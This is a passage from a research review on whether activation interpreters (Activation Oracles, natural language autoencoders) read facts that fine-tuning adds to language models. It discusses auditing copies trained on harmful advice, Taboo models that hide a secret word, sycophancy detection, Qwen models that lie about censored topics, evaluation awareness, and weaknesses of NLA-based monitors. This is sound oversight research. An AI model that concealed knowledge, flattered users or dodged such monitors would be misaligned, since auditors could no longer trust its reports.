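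The oracle received difference vectors for the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, so the text contained no clues about the fine-tuning data. It wrote ten descriptions, and an agent based on GPT-5 used them to form a hypothesis about what the copy had been trained on. A smaller model then graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5. Naming the rough topic earned a 2, and higher grades required some recognition that the copy was misaligned or that something was wrong with its advice.

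The oracle scored about 2 on average, the same as Minder and colleagues' method, which had the advantage of being tuned for each task. Agents that could only talk to the models scored slightly lower. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether a score above 2 was possible for most of these copies. The rubric was written for broadly misaligned models, but the chat data had prevented broad misalignment in five of the six copies. Only the Qwen copy trained on risky financial advice was noticeably misaligned on unrelated questions, in 18 percent of its answers.

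However, this ceiling is not strict. The other copies still gave bad advice within their own subjects, and a hypothesis such as "medical advice, but something is off about it" would have earned a 3. A score of 2 may therefore mean that the oracle reported the subject but missed what was wrong with the advice. The audit is weak evidence for or against compositional rules, because an interpreter can earn a 2 by recognizing one prominent direction, such as "finance". If the hypothesis connects finance with recklessness, the agent may have made that connection itself after reading ten descriptions.

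Blasi Núñez and colleagues later repeated the audit with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same kinds of advice. The average grades conceal large differences between the copies:

| Fine-tuning data | Minder and colleagues' method | Activation Oracle | NLA | Chat with the models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
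| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The target models differ from those in the original audit, so the grades are not comparable, but they show that grades well above 2 are possible. With the oracle's descriptions, the agent identified both the subject and the danger for the finance copy, but only the subject for the medical one. Risky investment is a familiar concept, whereas harmful medical advice may require the interpreter to combine two concepts that go together less often. That would fit an interpreter with good primitives and weak rules, though three copies are far too few to establish it.

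The NLA fell short because its descriptions usually open with a label for the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mention the subject only in passing or not at all. The agent took the labels for the main finding and rarely concluded that the copy was misaligned. The descriptions did contain some of the necessary information, so the low grades understate what the NLA could read.

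### How language models bind

A central dispute in the 1980s was whether neural networks can bind arbitrary concepts. There is now good evidence that language models do this for facts stated in their prompt. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts that place two people in different capitals, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer questions about Alice and Bob correctly, a model must keep track of which country goes with which person.

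They propose that the model attaches a binding ID to each pair. The activation at "Alice" is the sum of a vector for Alice and a vector for "first pair", and the activation at "France" is the sum of a vector for France and a matching vector for "first pair":

activation at a name = name + ID of its pair
activation at a country = country + ID of its pair

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's. The researchers tested this on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to swap the IDs of the countries, the names, or both. These are the shares of answers that agreed with the original text:

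| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of IDs reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them, as the proposal predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The IDs are also largely independent of what they bind. In prompts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the IDs and measured the model's accuracy. It was 88 percent with IDs estimated from the same task, 80 percent with IDs from a task about fruits, 71 percent with IDs from a task about colored shapes, and 31 percent with random vectors, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the rule is general, though not universal. IDs from a task with short biographies gave only 47 percent accuracy,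 and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where the model used another mechanism.

Binding IDs work by addition, but they avoid the problem in the example with the dog and the man because Alice and France have separate activations, each with its own label. If the model added all four activations together, the sum would not show who lives where. An interpreter that reads a single vector may therefore lack information available to one that reads several tokens, however good its rules are.

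Models with more to keep track of use several methods at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three of them in nine models with an ingenious swap. One prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers take the last token's activation from the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the run on the first. The output depends on what that activation contains:

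- **Position.** If it points to the second pair, the model answers "jam".
- **Name.** If it points to whatever goes with Ann, the model answers "ale".
- **Answer.** If it points directly to the pie, the model answers "pie".

All three kinds of pointer affect the output. When the prompt contains 20 pairs, the model relies mainly on position for the first and last pairs. In the middle, position accounts for only about 20 percent of the model's behavior, and the model relies more on the other two. A formula that combines the three predicts the model's output probabilities with 95 percent agreement.

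These pointers can mislead anyone testing an interpreter. Before retrieval, the last token's activation may contain "second pair" and nothing about jam. An interpreter that reads this activation correctly cannot name the jam, because what the pointer refers to is stored at a different token. Its failure would not show whether it has learned the rule.

More recent work covers relations and facts that change. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that two directions in an attribute's activation encode which entity it belongs to and which relation connects them. Moving the activation for "Berlin" along these directions changes which questions the model answers with "Berlin". *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identifies a small group of attention heads that update a binding when the text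 changes it. Gemma and Llama models both have these heads but encode the binding differently within them, so an interpreter's rules for one family may not work for the other.

All of this concerns facts in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish using these facts from recalling facts stored in the weights, and a copy that learned about Maria Silva through fine-tuning may not use binding IDs for her.

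### Whether interpreters keep track of roles

The clearest test would be to reverse the roles in a sentence, asking an interpreter to read activations for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" and say who did the biting in each. The analogy experiment does not test roles because, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues acknowledge, it covers only linear analogies between isolated words. Taboo and the gender test do not test them either, because each requires only a single concept.

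Even the question about Maria Silva's favorite food requires less binding than it seems to. Her six attributes are all of different types. If the activation at her name contains "pizza" and "mancala", which is a board game, an interpreter can identify the food without decoding how either relates to her. It also doesn't need to identify the person, because the activation comes from her name. Binding would matter if the biographies said that she loves pizza and hates sushi, or that her brother loves sushi. An interpreter that can't distinguish roles would then have no basis for choosing between the two foods.

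Some of the tasks used to train Activation Oracles do reward learning about roles. In half of the context-prediction examples, the oracle has to produce nearby words in the right order from a single activation. In other tasks, it has to judge whether a stated relation between two things is true, or whether one sentence follows from another. But general knowledge is often enough to get these right. An oracle that detects "dog", "bite" and "man" can guess that the dog did the biting, so a test of roles should include sentences where the less likely participant performs the action.

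Oracles may also have inherited their rules from the target model, which can already match binding IDs across tokens. If the oracle receives activations from both "Alice" and "France", its own attention heads might match the IDs as the target's would. This would work only if the IDs remain recognizable after the method moves them to an early layer of the oracle and changes their strength.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention that could help test this. The intervention estimates the average activations for questions about the first pair and for questions about the second, then replaces one average with the other in prompts about entities not used in the estimate. If an interpreter's description of the activation also switched pairs, the interpreter would have to be reading the binding and not just the concepts.

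### What rules add to shared primitives

Rules of this kind cannot replace shared primitives. If fine-tuning gave "pizza" a new direction, even an interpreter that had perfectly learned the rules for encoding who likes what could not identify the food. But an interpreter needs no such rules to identify a Taboo word, or the subject of a copy's training data, from one familiar direction.

The two explanations therefore predict different mistakes. An interpreter that has the primitives but lacks the rules should name the right concepts but attach them to the wrong people or roles. If it has the rules but is given an unfamiliar direction, it should get the structure right and the content wrong. For instance, it might report that Maria Silva has a favorite food but name the wrong one. This second mistake is hard to distinguish from an ordinary guess, because the question already mentions a favorite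 food.

Comparing the four NLAs gives some reason to doubt that transfer succeeds because of skill at composition. The NLA for Llama-3.3-70B was by far the best at analogies in the later positions, but its performance dropped the most on fine-tuned copies. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, on prompts about the Taboo game, it explained 24 to 39 percentage points less of the variance for the copies than for the original model. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was poor at analogies in most of those positions, yet it reconstructed activations from Qwen's fine-tuned copies slightly better than those from the original.

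Part of the reason is that fine-tuning moved the Llama activations further. But the Llama NLA also lost more accuracy than the others for the same amount of movement. It started with higher accuracy, so even its worst results were comparable to those of the Qwen NLA on the original Qwen model. Reconstructing an activation is also different from naming the right fact, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Still, if general rules for combining concepts were the main source of transfer, one would expect the NLA that handles new combinations best to transfer best to fine-tuned copies, and it did not.

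## Third explanation: surface similarity

An interpreter can also answer correctly about a fine-tuned copy of a model without reading anything that fine-tuning added. The copy's activations may be so close to the original's that the interpreter's answers for the original are still correct. The interpreter may recover the text that the copy was processing and answer from that. Or it may answer from what it learned in its own training, since it is a capable language model itself.

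### How far fine-tuning moves activations

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured closeness directly, using the activation shift. In symbols, it is

shift = MSE(h_ft, h_orig) / σ²

where h_ft is the copy's activation, h_orig is the original's, and σ² is the variance of the original's activations across neutral prompts. To compute MSE, the researchers rescale both vectors to length √d, where d is the number of entries, and divide the squared distance between them by d. They score an NLA's reconstructions in the same unit, as the fraction of variance explained:

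FVE = 1 − (average of MSE(h, ĥ)) / σ²

Here ĥ is the vector the reconstructor produces from the description of h. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the original model's average activation would score about 0.

For each copy, they took ten neutral sentences, such as one about a train leaving platform four, and ten prompts on the subject of its fine-tuning. They read activations at four points in each. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE for the 20 Taboo copies of each model:

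| Target model | Shift, neutral | Shift, Taboo prompts | FVE change, neutral | FVE change, Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

On neutral text, the median shifts lie between 0.088 and 0.177. These are ratios of squared distances, so fine-tuning moves an activation about 30 to 40 percent as far as a change of prompt typically does. Unsurprisingly, an NLA trained on the original still works on this text. Reconstruction also did not change significantly for the Qwen copies trained on harmful advice or for Human-Like-Qwen, the copy with a more conversational tone, but it collapsed for Qwen-Coder, which was trained on trillions of further tokens.

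If closeness alone explained transfer, reconstruction should get steadily worse as activations shift further. It does in Llama-3.3-70B, where the correlation between the shift and the change in FVE is −0.74. The correlation is weak in the Gemma models (−0.32 and −0.26) and near zero in Qwen2.5-7B (0.05).

The size of the losses is informative too. Suppose an NLA ignored fine-tuning and reconstructed each activation as if it came from the original model. Its error would then combine its usual error with the movement caused by fine-tuning. If the two point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, and so

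change in FVE = −shift

If the descriptions did not follow the shift at all, each unit of shift would lower FVE by one unit. The measured drop per unit was 0.28 for Llama, 0.10 and 0.08 for the two Gemma models, and zero for Qwen, so the descriptions seem to follow much of the shift. Fine-tuning may also have kept the drop small by making a copy's activations more alike and so easier to reconstruct. This would raise FVE because σ² always comes from the original model. A similar effect may explain why the NLA reconstructs Qwen's Taboo copies better than Qwen itself.

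A high FVE is also weak evidence that a description names the right fact. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a monitor model used NLA descriptions to tell a true account of an activation from false ones. It made no errors when the false accounts described eight other activations. When the false account was the true one with one word mechanically changed, it scored between 0.480 and 0.509, where 0.5 is guessing. It did somewhat better, at 0.602, on false accounts that a judge had confirmed as false. Reading a Taboo secret requires getting one word right, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an interpreter can do it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* likewise found that scores on all its tests improved early in an NLA's training, but that longer training could lower scores on some of its auditing tasks.

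### Why closeness cannot supply a new fact

Imagine an interpreter that finds the most similar activation in its training data and repeats the answer that went with it. It remembers three activations at people's names:

food unknown = (10, 0, 0), likes pizza = (10, 4, 0), likes sushi = (10, −4, 0)

The original model's activation at "Silva" is (10, 0, 0). Four fine-tuned copies move it in different ways:

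| Change made by fine-tuning | New activation | Distance moved | Interpreter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small step toward pizza | (10, 1, 0) | 1 | unknown |
| Large step toward pizza | (10, 3, 0) | 3 | pizza |
| Large step toward sushi | (10, −3, 0) | 3 | sushi |
| Large step in a new direction | (10, 0, 3) | 3 | unknown |

The last three copies have moved equally far and have the same activation shift, yet they get three different answers. Closeness to the original's activation at "Silva" only preserves the old answer, as in the first and last rows. In the two middle rows, the interpreter succeeds because the copy's activation resembles one that the original model produces for somebody else, who likes pizza or sushi. The activations are similar because the copy represents the food along the same direction as the original, as the first explanation claims.

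The closeness of the vectors can therefore explain why an interpreter still correctly describes what both models already represent, such as a text's topic or tone. It can't explain the Taboo results, because all the copies of a model start from the same activation on the same prompt but hide different words. It explains even less about the results with difference vectors, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues think are probably unlike anything in an NLA's training.

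### Answering from recovered text

Oracles get a lot of practice at recovering text, because most of their training is context prediction. Karvonen and colleagues chose this task partly because it needs no hand-labeled data. A member of their team explained in an online discussion that repeating a text would be trivial for a model that could see it, but recovering it from activations is hard enough for the model to learn from.

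Some researchers explicitly train interpreters to do text inversion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct passages of up to 64 tokens and scores the reconstruction itself, for example by how well its proper nouns and numbers match the source. A second model then answers questions from the reconstructed text. This is a reasonable way to learn what text an activation encodes, but it is a problem to treat the answers as evidence of what the target model knows or intends, since an auditor who already has the text learns nothing new from them.

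Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier benchmarks require activations at all. By privileged information they mean information that is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. The benchmark asks about real-world facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target model processes a text about the subject, and the interpreter gets the activations and the question. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, without activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of question:

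| Model | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The trained interpreter had to use the activations, because it never saw the text, so a tie does not show that it ignored them. But it may have needed only the subject's name from them, since it can supply the facts about currencies and athletes itself. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from reading the target's knowledge.

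The researchers then tested whether activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut to work:

1. Train a copy of Llama to reconstruct texts from activations, using 8.8 million passages.
2. Reconstruct each benchmark text from its activations at layer 15.
3. Give another copy of Llama the reconstruction and the question, but no activations.

| Question | Interpreter, layer 15 | Reconstructed text |
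|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues write that inversion always wins when both methods use only layer 15, but their figures show the interpreter ahead on both questions about athletes. With Llama, the interpreter also beat the text-only baseline on these two questions, so layer 15 may already hold some of what the target knows about an athlete. Another possible explanation is that the interpreter has learned to answer briefly, whereas ordinary chat models are wordy, and an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

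Text inversion depends on familiar directions. When the researchers trained Ministral to interpret Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of question. It averages 0.68 when answering from text, so it presumably failed to recover the subjects from the activations. Shared primitives and text inversion are therefore not strict rivals, because an interpreter needs shared primitives to recover text from another model's activations. The two explanations differ over whether the interpreter uses those primitives to read the words of the prompt or something the other model has added to them.

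### The same tokens in different states

Questions about well-known facts are an easy target for this criticism. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles on a model's reasoning, and tried to design the tests so that recovered text would not help. One of them uses pairs of problems. In the complete version, a swimming pool is 25 meters long and 10 meters wide. In the incomplete version, the prompt gives only its area, and Qwen3-32B becomes visibly confused as it works. From 25 such pairs, the researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. They compared three conditions:

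| Prompt | Text at the point tested | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the first condition | 57% |

The first and third conditions have identical tokens at the point tested but different text before them. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly named what was missing.

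Text inversion predicts this result, but there are other possible explanations. The activations at a bland phrase may not encode that a measurement is missing, even if its absence causes the model trouble later. A probe trained on the same phrases could check this. The oracle's probabilities may also have changed without changing its answer. Results on AObench support a less pessimistic reading. It includes a similar test, which feeds the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report that their new training recipe improved this score significantly, so at least part of the problem seems to come from how the first oracles were trained. However, an answer that changes with the context can still be wrong.

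A second test edits the model's earlier reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues began with cases in which the oracle's answer correctly gave the reason the model was about to backtrack, or reconsider a step. They edited the reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but didn't change the tokens whose activations the oracle reads. In one case, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle received only the activations at ". Wait," and its answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit".

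Across 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, did not update it in five, and updated it incorrectly in two. In all eight successes, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens whose activations it was reading. The keyword was not among those tokens, so the oracle must have read it from activations that had carried it forward. However, an auditor could have found the same keyword by reading the earlier text.

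The largest of these tests covered 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B changes course while doing arithmetic. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for the change at about 230, or 10 percent. After the researchers removed the cases in which a language model could give the reason from the preceding text alone, about 100 remained, or roughly 5 percent of the original 2,300.

The removed half is not proven text inversion, because the oracle may not have inferred a reason from the text even where that was possible. The remaining 100 are not necessarily successes at reading internal states either, because the oracle answered three questions at each point and some vague answers would have fitted by luck. Grading each answer against the reason for a different point would estimate how often that happens.

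Other baselines give mixed results. A language model that saw only the tokens at the point tested was right in none of 181 cases, and when it also saw the user's prompt, it was right in 51. Bauer and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, comparing the original oracle with the model's own explanations based on the full text. The oracle did as well as the model when given about 20 activations, and better when given 50. They also once trained a model on the oracle's task with the full text instead of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of this run to offer it as strong evidence. Even a reliable tie would be ambiguous, since a model with the same weights and the full text can compute the same activations itself.

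Arithmetic without written reasoning is a cleaner test, because the answer does not appear in the text. When asked which number Qwen was about to produce, the oracle output "the number 10" for problems whose answers included −8369 and 138. Jakkli and colleagues did not rule out that the right number was among its less likely answers.

### Where the oracles succeeded

The same post reports three positive results:

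- **Multiple choice.** Given four plausible reasons for a change of course, the oracle picked the right one 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the tokens. With 15 questions, this is a difference of about three answers.
- **Neighboring tokens.** The oracle scored 0.38 at predicting the next token in the model's reasoning and 0.45 at recovering previous ones, on the F1 scale from 0 to 1. A language model with the same tokens scored 0.30 and 0.20. The post gives no sample size for this test.
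- **Steering.** The researchers added a "pirate" vector to the model's activations at different strengths. At a strength of 0.15 the model's text had hardly changed, and a language model reading it noticed nothing. The oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

The second result is text inversion, and the large gap on previous tokens shows how good oracles are at it. Text inversion can't explain the third result, because the text contained no sign of pirates. However, the post reports that result for only one vector, which may have been an easy one because the oracle's training data includes Pan and colleagues' question set, which contains instructions to talk like a pirate.

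Jakkli and colleagues suggest that the successes on Taboo and similar copies are of the same kind. They cite Minder and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector to a copy's activations. On this view, an oracle reads real information in these copies, but that information is much more prominent than what an ordinary model represents while reasoning about a swimming pool.

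### One prompt, three secrets

The best way to answer the text inversion objection is to keep the text the same and change only the weights. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with four target models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. For each model, they used three Taboo copies, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and applied the original model's NLA without further training. Four prompts asked for the secret, none of which contained any of the three words. All three copies of a model process exactly the same text until they start to reply.

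If the NLA's descriptions depended only on the text, they would name "moon" equally often for all three copies. The table shows how often a description named the copy's own secret, and how often it named one of the other two, over all token positions before the reply:

| Target model | Own secret | Another copy's secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
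| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

For example, at one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the NLA for Gemma-3-12B described moon trivia for one copy, word associations with "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third. Nobody had asked the NLA about a secret, so a leading question can't have produced these descriptions either.

The percentages are less precise than they look, since they come from only four prompts and three words, and neighboring positions in a prompt are far from independent. But the columns differ at least fourfold in every model, and usually by much more, which text inversion cannot explain. In a comparable test of oracles, with the fixed neutral replies that Bersia and Gaintseva used, the original model's oracle still named the secret word about two thirds of the time. These results support Karvonen and colleagues' claim that interpreters can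 recover what a model learned in fine-tuning even if it does not appear in the text.

For Llama-3.3-70B, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues also found the word before the reply began, at 21 percent of positions in the user's message, compared with 15 percent in the reply. The NLA was therefore not simply picking up hints that the copy had written.

### A score at chance that hides a signal

A second reply concerns how researchers score the oracles. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 prompts for which Qwen3-32B reliably changes its answer when the user states a preference, although its written reasoning never mentions the user. They asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" The oracle's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, which probably inflated the figure.

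AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Accuracy depends on a cutoff as well. Suppose the oracle gives "Yes" these probabilities for four sycophantic replies, which follow the user's preference, and four honest ones:

| Replies | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Honest | 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |

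All eight probabilities are below one half, so the oracle answers "No" every time and its accuracy is 50 percent. But the sycophantic reply has the higher probability in 15 of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairings of a sycophantic reply with an honest one, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The activations have clearly influenced the oracle's probabilities, though not its answers.

The flattery test by Bauer and colleagues shows this pattern, with an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They attribute the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues largely to the same tendency.

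This reply is not quite on target, because the 0.55 and 0.60 were AUCs already. The two groups may have got different results because they used different models and data. Another possibility is that Jakkli and colleagues computed AUC from the oracle's final answers, not from its probabilities. In that case AUC reduces to

(share of sycophantic replies called "Yes" + share of honest replies called "No") / 2

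and an oracle that always says "No" gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, just as with accuracy. The post does not say which scores went into the calculation.

The AUC of 0.83 shows that the oracle's probabilities contain a signal about sycophancy, but that signal may come from the text. Reasoning that works backward from a preferred answer may read differently from honest reasoning, and an oracle could detect the difference in text it recovers from the activations. Comparing the oracle's AUC with that of a text-only model on the same replies would show how much of the 0.83 depends on the activations.

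Researchers have begun to score oracles more carefully. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They compare the scores the oracle gives to the two words, and they present the options in both orders in case it favors the last one.

### What the interpreter already knows

Qwen3 models know facts about topics that the Chinese government censors, but they often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle could reveal what a model was withholding. They used three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The Qwen3 oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 model, so it knows these facts too. To see whether it needed the activations, the researchers also ran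 it without any, and gave an ordinary Qwen model the transcript. The table shows how often each detected censorship:

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The totals are five, seven and five out of nine. Nine is far too small a sample to conclude that activations make the oracle worse, but a correct answer on this test is clearly not evidence that the oracle read it from the target. The oracle also distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, but this is unimpressive because the topic is in the prompt.

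The oracle's answers were less censored than ordinary Qwen's in some of these runs. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training it to answer all kinds of questions, including ones about hidden instructions, weakened the censorship it had inherited. When the oracle reveals something its target withholds, an auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether the oracle read it from the activations or is just less censored.

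*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check, and also using tasks that can't be solved from recovered text. The check adds little when Taboo copies with different secrets get identical prompts, because an interpreter without activations would give the same answer for every copy. It matters most for facts the interpreter could have learned elsewhere. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues went further and gave the target and the interpreter different knowledge about invented people, so they could tell whether an answer came from the target's knowledge or the interpreter's.

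### Which successes this accounts for

Text inversion and the interpreter's own knowledge are strongest in combination. The recovered text provides the subject, and the interpreter provides the fact. Together with nearby vectors, they cover some of the successes that researchers have reported, but not others:

| Reported success | Can surface similarity explain it? |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing lightly fine-tuned copies on neutral text | Largely, because the activations stay fairly close to the original's |
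| Facts about currencies, athletes and stars | Yes, from the subject's name and the interpreter's own knowledge |
| Censored topics | Yes, in the same way |
| Instructions encoded in base64 | Possibly, if the oracle recovers the string and decodes it |
| Reasons for backtracking | About half of the correct answers, and perhaps more |
| Sycophancy, at an AUC of 0.83 | Unclear without a text-only score |
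| User's gender | No, if the prompts do not give it away |
| A weak "pirate" steering vector | No |
| Taboo secrets on identical prompts | No |
| Subject of fine-tuning, from difference vectors on unrelated text | No |

In the last four cases, fine-tuning or steering made one concept or label stand out in the activations. When nobody had added such a concept and the text contained no clues, as with the swimming pools and the arithmetic, the released oracles did little better than chance. For ordinary models, surface similarity should therefore be the default explanation of a correct answer until a control rules it out. The Taboo results need one of the other two explanations.

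Maria Silva's favorite food falls between these cases. Text inversion can recover only her name from the prompt, and the interpreter's own knowledge can provide only a guess at what someone with that name might eat. That guess can still match by chance the food that the copy learned, and it will match more often if the biographies use only a few popular dishes.

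## How facts learned in fine-tuning are represented

Whether an interpreter can read Maria Silva's favorite food from an activation depends on when the fine-tuned copy adds it there. The weights of the copies in this test must contain facts like this one, because the copies correctly answer more than 80 percent of open questions about the invented people. But a copy could add "pizza" to the activation as soon as it processes her name, or only once a question about food follows.

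### What the activation at "Silva" could contain

There are three main possibilities:

- **The attribute.** Fine-tuning changed the earlier layers so that they add the "pizza" direction at "Silva".
- **An identifier.** The activation only shows that this is Maria Silva. Later layers use it to fetch "pizza" when the text asks about food.
- **The name alone.** The activation has no connection to her food, and an interpreter that answers "pizza" has guessed from the name.

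Shared primitives can explain a correct answer only if the activation contains the attribute. Compositional rules also require the attribute, and they matter if the activation also contains a food she hates. If the activation contains only the name, surface similarity is the remaining explanation. If it contains an identifier instead, none of the three explains a correct answer, because an interpreter without the fine-tuned weights should then fail.

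To see why, suppose researchers train two copies that differ only in whether Maria Silva likes pizza or sushi. One interpreter, which has the original model's weights, reads both:

| What fine-tuning changed | Pizza copy at "Silva" | Sushi copy at "Silva" | Interpreter's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, which write the food | name + pizza | name + sushi | 100% |
| Later layers, which fetch the food | name | name | 50% |

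In the second row, both copies give the interpreter the same vector. It has to answer both in the same way, so it is wrong about at least one. More training on the original model's activations would not help. If h is the activation and W′ the new weights, the copy computes

food = g(h, question, W′)

while the interpreter has h and the question but not W′.

Fine-tuning could also replace the name with an arbitrary code, such as a new direction for "person 37". Getting the food from that code would require a table matching codes to foods, which is in the copy's later layers. An interpreter built from the copy would have those layers, so a correct answer would not show that the activation contained the food. The same is true of Patchscopes run on the copy.

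An interpreter cannot distinguish an identifier from a bare name, so telling them apart requires questioning the copy. Since the copies answer most open questions, they must be using the name to find the facts somewhere. The third possibility therefore cannot explain how the copies answer, though it can still describe how an interpreter does.

### How models recall facts from pre-training

Research on facts learned in pre-training gives some support to each of the first two possibilities. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked the last token from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", over a few layers at a time in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent, so information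 about the subject must move to the last token in those layers.

They then examined the subject's last token before that transfer. They applied the logit lens to its activation, took the 50 most likely tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". These words came mainly from the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

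The model thus gathers many attributes at a name before it reaches the rest of the sentence, but some are only loosely related to the name. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the Indonesian president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta". Geva and colleagues also found that attention heads usually extract the requested attribute and often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. To that extent, the answer comes from later weights, as in the second possibility.

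The parts of a model that recall facts may vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall in Qwen models is concentrated in the early attention layers, for unclear reasons. The best place to look for the fact about Maria Silva's food may therefore differ between a Qwen copy and a Llama copy.

Whether a model can answer questions about a fact it has learned also depends on the training texts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people, and tested them on the other half. The models had memorized the biographies, with over 99 percent accuracy on the first token of each fact, but they answered almost none of the test questions correctly. A much larger model trained on each person's biography 1,350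 times did no better. Accuracy improved when the training data included varied versions of each biography.

A plausible reason is that a model trained on one fixed biography can store each fact as the continuation of the sentence before it. When the wording and order vary, only the person's name reliably predicts the fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) concludes from this work that fine-tuning can extract the knowledge that a model encodes linearly at the entity.

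By this standard, the texts about Maria Silva should favor the first possibility. Karvonen and colleagues generated 500 texts about her in 15 styles of biography and 20 styles of interview, and trained the copy on each text three times. But they started from trained models and fine-tuned them with LoRA, so results for models trained from scratch may not apply.

### What fine-tuning builds on

Mehri and Schütze tested how new facts build on old ones. They took a relation a model already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on the labels for some places, presenting them as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents. They then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

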